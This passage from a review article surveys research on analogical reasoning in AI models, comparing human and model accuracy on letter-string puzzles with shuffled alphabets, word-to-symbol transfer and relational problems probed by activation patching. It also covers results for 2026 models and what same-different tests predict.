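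The last three columns separate the steps of the task. InternVL3.5 scored 20 to 41 points higher when it was given the exact edits and didn't have to infer them from A and B. It gained another 9 to 27 points when it was shown the edited photograph and didn't have to predict the result either. Inferring the relation was therefore harder than predicting the result, except with four edits, where the two were equally hard. Qwen3-VL 8B, the only other model in this comparison, gave a similar result.

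The human scores come from ten questions per row, so 90% means one mistake. Two people answered each question, settled their disagreements and knew the list of possible edits, so the human baseline is generous. Qwen2.5-VL's 52% on the longest edits is also suspect, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that it or one other model could answer from the edited photograph.

Results on the two tests differ about which step is the bottleneck, partly because each test makes a different step easy. KiVA uses one change, and the subject picks its exact form from a short list, so working it out is easier than recognizing it in a new object. VisAnalog combines several edits and gives the model no list, so most of the difficulty is in working them out. The size and colour patterns of Minegishi and colleagues are easy in both respects, because a few words such as "small, large, small" capture the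 relation completely and the model can check those words against each option. A reflected teapot or a photograph with two quarters swapped is much harder to put into words that a model can check, so the gains from chain of thought on size and colour patterns may not carry over to such relations.

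## Letter-string analogies with unfamiliar alphabets

If abc becomes abd, what does pqrs become? Most people answer pqrt, moving the last letter one step along the alphabet, as in the change from abc to abd. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles in the 1980s as a small, tidy domain for studying analogy. Relational match-to-sample (RMTS) needs only "same" and "different", but most letter-string puzzles also need order (d comes after c) and position (the last letter changed). There is no strictly correct answer. For example, pqrd follows the rule "replace the last letter with d", so researchers usually count the answer that most people prefer as correct.

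Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a large set of puzzles from six kinds of change. (Taylor Webb also co-designed the ESBN.)

| Change | Example | What the solver needs from the alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde → abcde | Nothing |
| Sort | adcbe → abcde | The order of the letters given |
| Extend the sequence | abcd → abcde | The next letter |
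| Successor | abcd → abce | The next letter |
| Predecessor | bcde → acde | The previous letter |
| Fix the sequence | abcwe → abcde | The letter that belongs in the gap |

Some puzzles also contained extra differences, called generalizations, between the example and the string to be changed. The string might have doubled letters (iijjkkll) or run backwards (lkji).

GPT-3 did better on letter-string analogies than a group of 57 university students. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, so on puzzles that the students got right half the time, GPT-3 would get about 64% right. Most of the advantage came from puzzles without generalizations. GPT-3 also beat students at filling in the missing entry in grids of digits, though people were better at judging which of two stories had the same causal structure as a third. Webb and his colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general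 ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

### Shuffled letters and symbols

GPT-3's training text contains the alphabet many times, and probably some of these puzzles as well. One way to check for memorization is to change the usual conditions of a task while keeping the reasoning the same, which *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls a counterfactual task. A solver with a general procedure should do about as well on it as on the original task.

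Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, gave GPT-3 a prompt that wrote out a shuffled alphabet beginning x, y, l, k, w, b. They also widened the steps from one letter to two, so xylk becomes xylb. GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of change, while 121 students did about as well as on the ordinary puzzles. GPT-3 still did well at removing a repeated letter and fairly well at sorting, neither of which requires producing a letter that isn't already in the string. However, a caption in the same paper lists sorting among the kinds that declined.

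Hodel and West tested whether GPT-3 could handle the shuffled alphabet without the wider steps. They used a lenient threshold, counting 30% of its original accuracy as a pass, but GPT-3 still failed on predecessor problems.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested 263 people and three GPT models on the ordinary alphabet, on alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters moved, and on alphabets with symbols in place of letters. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over all of these alphabets.

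| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

On puzzles without generalizations, people's accuracy hardly changed across alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell, most with symbols. The symbol puzzles without generalizations covered only successors and predecessors, so part of the models' drop may come from a harder mix of problems, though people's accuracy didn't drop on the same mix. The contrast faded with more generalizations because people did badly too.

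Lewis and Mitchell also altered the grids of digits. When they moved the blank from the bottom right corner to a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. Replacing the digits with symbols changed neither score much. The symbol grids left out rules about rising or falling numbers, so the remaining problems depended mostly on which items matched.

### Was the problem counting?

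Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabet tests something besides analogy. They argue that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, which requires precise counting, and that language models are bad at counting.

One test used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Given the puzzle "bfzt becomes bfzn, so what does pdic become?", such a model can look up the letters' positions in the unfamiliar alphabet and find that 6, 7, 8, 9 becomes 6, 7, 8, 10. The letters of pdic are at 21, 22, 23, 24, so the answer is 21, 22, 23, 25, or pdis. GPT-4 did this without being told to. With code it did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code scored 21.7%. The code-writing version scored 22.5% when told not to use code, so the code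 was responsible for the improvement. Chain of thought helped a little but left GPT-4 well below people.

According to an earlier version of the paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), the researchers graded the code-writing model by hand on only 120 puzzles. A score near 50% on that many puzzles has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the finding that the model did "about as well as people" is approximate.

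Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. To solve the puzzle above, a person can see from the printed alphabet that n comes straight after t and s straight after c, without knowing that c is the 24th letter. They had also checked that the models could follow the order of the new alphabets. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly, and it named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time even when the letters had moved from their usual places.

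A result from Webb and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they showed GPT-4 two letters at most two places apart in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 gave the correct distance only 10.8% of the time. Guessing among the possible distances would have scored at least 20%.

The two checks test different abilities, though. Lewis and Mitchell named the relation ("next") and asked for the letter, which a model can produce by finding the given letter in the listed alphabet and copying its neighbour. Webb and his co-authors gave two letters and asked for the relation. Solving an analogy puzzle also requires identifying the relation, since the solver isn't told that the change from t to n is "next". GPT-4 may therefore have been able to apply a relation in the new alphabet but not to recognize one. The comparison is loose, because the two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets.

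If that is right, the failure involved more than counting. Working out how two items are related is half of an analogy, and code did that half by turning the puzzle into one about consecutive numbers, which are very familiar. Webb and his co-authors fairly reply that people also solve new problems by recasting them as familiar ones. The result with code shows that GPT-4 could complete the analogy once it had a usable description of the letters, but not that it could produce the description without help. Difficulty counting along an alphabet also doesn't explain why performance fell on the digit grids, where only the position of the blank changed.

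### Children on the same puzzles

Adults who volunteer for online studies may be unusually good at puzzles, so a comparison with children is useful. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models on five short puzzles in each of three alphabets. The alphabets were Latin, Greek and an invented list of keyboard symbols, each shown in order. The table gives percentage accuracy.

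| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models outscored the children on the familiar alphabet, but all four scored lower than the children on symbols. Unlike the children, the models were limited to ten tokens per answer, which left no room for chain of thought, so their scores reflect what they can do without it.

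Stevenson and colleagues then tested each rule by itself. All four models could repeat a letter in every alphabet, but with symbols they all had trouble with "two places after" and "before". This pattern fits a model that finds an item in the list and copies what follows. Claude 3.5 named the next or previous item equally well in all three alphabets when asked directly, but its analogy score still fell by 22 points.

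The models also made a kind of mistake that the people never made. If de becomes dff, then gh should become gii, but a model sometimes answered gff, copying letters from the example. This is the letter-string equivalent of the object match. Such answers made up 5% of Claude 3.5's total and 21% of Gemma's.

### From words to strings

*LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) tests whether solvers can transfer a relation from words to symbols. If "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, then "oval" should go with c c. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B did about as well as university students on this basic version.

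When the researchers shuffled the order of the lines in the puzzle, the students did as well as before and the models got worse. The researchers also replaced the words with unrelated ones (banana, fireplace, bean, plug), though the answer could still be worked out from the symbols alone. Students' scores fell by about 15 points, Claude's by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60. Both models did well when there were no words at all, so the irrelevant words must have caused the drop. The students' figure is rough because only eight of them saw the random-word version, with four questions each.

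Another set of puzzles depends on what the words mean. A horse is paired with four asterisks, an ant with six exclamation marks and a chicken with two exclamation marks. A human should get two asterisks, because the symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal and the number shows how many legs it has. Claude 3 matched the students on all four versions of this task. GPT-4 gave the expected answer about 70% of the time when number didn't matter and 20% to 30% of the time when it did.

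GPT-4's trouble with number supports the counting explanation, at least for GPT-4. Counting does not explain the effects of line order and random words, which persisted in Claude 3, the best model in the study. Musker and colleagues say their results partly support both sides of the dispute, which seems right.

### Encoding a relation and applying it

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of three open models to find where analogies fail. Their problems have the form "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to", with George Orwell as the answer. They kept only problems for which the model knew both facts, so a wrong answer wasn't simply due to not knowing who wrote *1984*. They also dropped problems the model could answer without the first pair.

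When a model answered correctly, the researchers could usually read the relation ("author of") from its activity at "Jane Austen" and "1984". When the model answered wrongly, they could read the relation much less often, although its activity still held other facts about the names.

They then tried two ways of correcting the wrong answers. The first was to replace the first pair with one that had worked in another problem with the same relation. If this fixed the answer, the model had probably failed to encode the relation from the original pair. For problems the model still got wrong, they used activation patching to copy the activity at "Jane Austen" to the word "as", which links the two pairs. If this helped, the relation was probably present but hadn't reached the place where the model needed it.

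| Repair | Gemma 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers fixed by a better first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| Remaining errors fixed by patching | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Wrong answers fixed in total | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

The models therefore fail at both encoding and applying relations, and neither failure dominates. Lee and colleagues note that people usually find it hard to identify the relation but easy to use it. The patching figures are probably too high because they come from the best-performing combination of layers. Patching could also have strengthened a weakly encoded relation, in which case it repaired encoding rather than application. Between 38% and 50% of the errors remained after both repairs.

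*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same division on synthetic tasks. The transformers draw analogies by lining up the relations of two domains in their internal geometry and then applying a mapping from one domain to the other. Pretrained language models showed the same trends.

### Models of 2026

The best models can now solve letter-string analogies in a shuffled alphabet. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on the puzzles from the reply by Webb and his co-authors, 600 with steps of one letter and 600 with steps of two.

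| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat people on the puzzles with steps of two, where people had scored 51.5%. GPT-5.4 apparently did not need to run code, since Long and colleagues describe no tool for doing so. It did need to reason, since its score on steps of one fell to 89.3% at the low-effort setting. That is still far above GPT-4's 21.7%, and it shows that language models can solve these puzzles outside the ordinary alphabet.

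These results all come from puzzles that use one shuffled alphabet, which has been public since 2023, so it may have been in the newer models' training data. The original test was designed to avoid this weakness. Repeating the test with a newly shuffled alphabet would settle the question with little effort.

The weaker models' errors were concentrated in fixing broken sequences. With steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B fixed a broken sequence 3% of the time and averaged about 75% on the other five kinds of change. GLM-5.3 fixed 7% and Kimi-K3 48%. Fixing a sequence requires more inference because the solver has to find the wrong letter and work out the spacing from the remaining letters before it can apply anything.

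Letter strings are also a narrow domain. *ARCANA* (Chen, 2026) tested analogies between real objects or physical events and changes to abstract grids. People solved them reliably, but a range of language models did clearly worse.

### What a same-different score predicts

The letter-string studies also test sameness, though they weren't designed to. In a shuffled alphabet, GPT-3 could still remove a repeated letter when it could no longer find a letter's successor. The four models that Stevenson and colleagues tested could repeat a symbol but not step backwards through a list of symbols. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could handle symbols in digit grids once the rules about order were removed. In all three cases, models from 2022 to 2024 applied sameness to new items but often failed to apply order.

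A likely reason is that a model can detect sameness by comparing the items presented. To find the letter after t in a new alphabet, it has to consult a list, and to recognize that t became n because n comes next, it has to search that list with no cue about what to look for. RMTS requires neither step, because it has only two relations and becomes identity matching once each pair is coded as same or different. A model could therefore score perfectly on RMTS and still fail at either of the steps that Lee and colleagues tried to repair.

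A good same-different score is therefore decent evidence that a model will handle other problems about which items match, but weak evidence that it will handle analogies based on order, number or meaning. Similarly, in Llama 3.1 70B, the attention heads that matter for ABA patterns only partly overlap with those that matter for letter strings.

A low score should be more informative, since a model that can't tell AA from AB ought to fail any analogy that depends on repetition. But the evidence for either prediction is indirect. GPT-5.4 is the only model tested both by Long and colleagues and in the picture trials, and one model can't show a correlation. It did almost perfectly on both, apart from scoring 82.5% when the relation was number. Nobody appears to have tested a range of models on both RMTS and letter strings built from the same new symbols.
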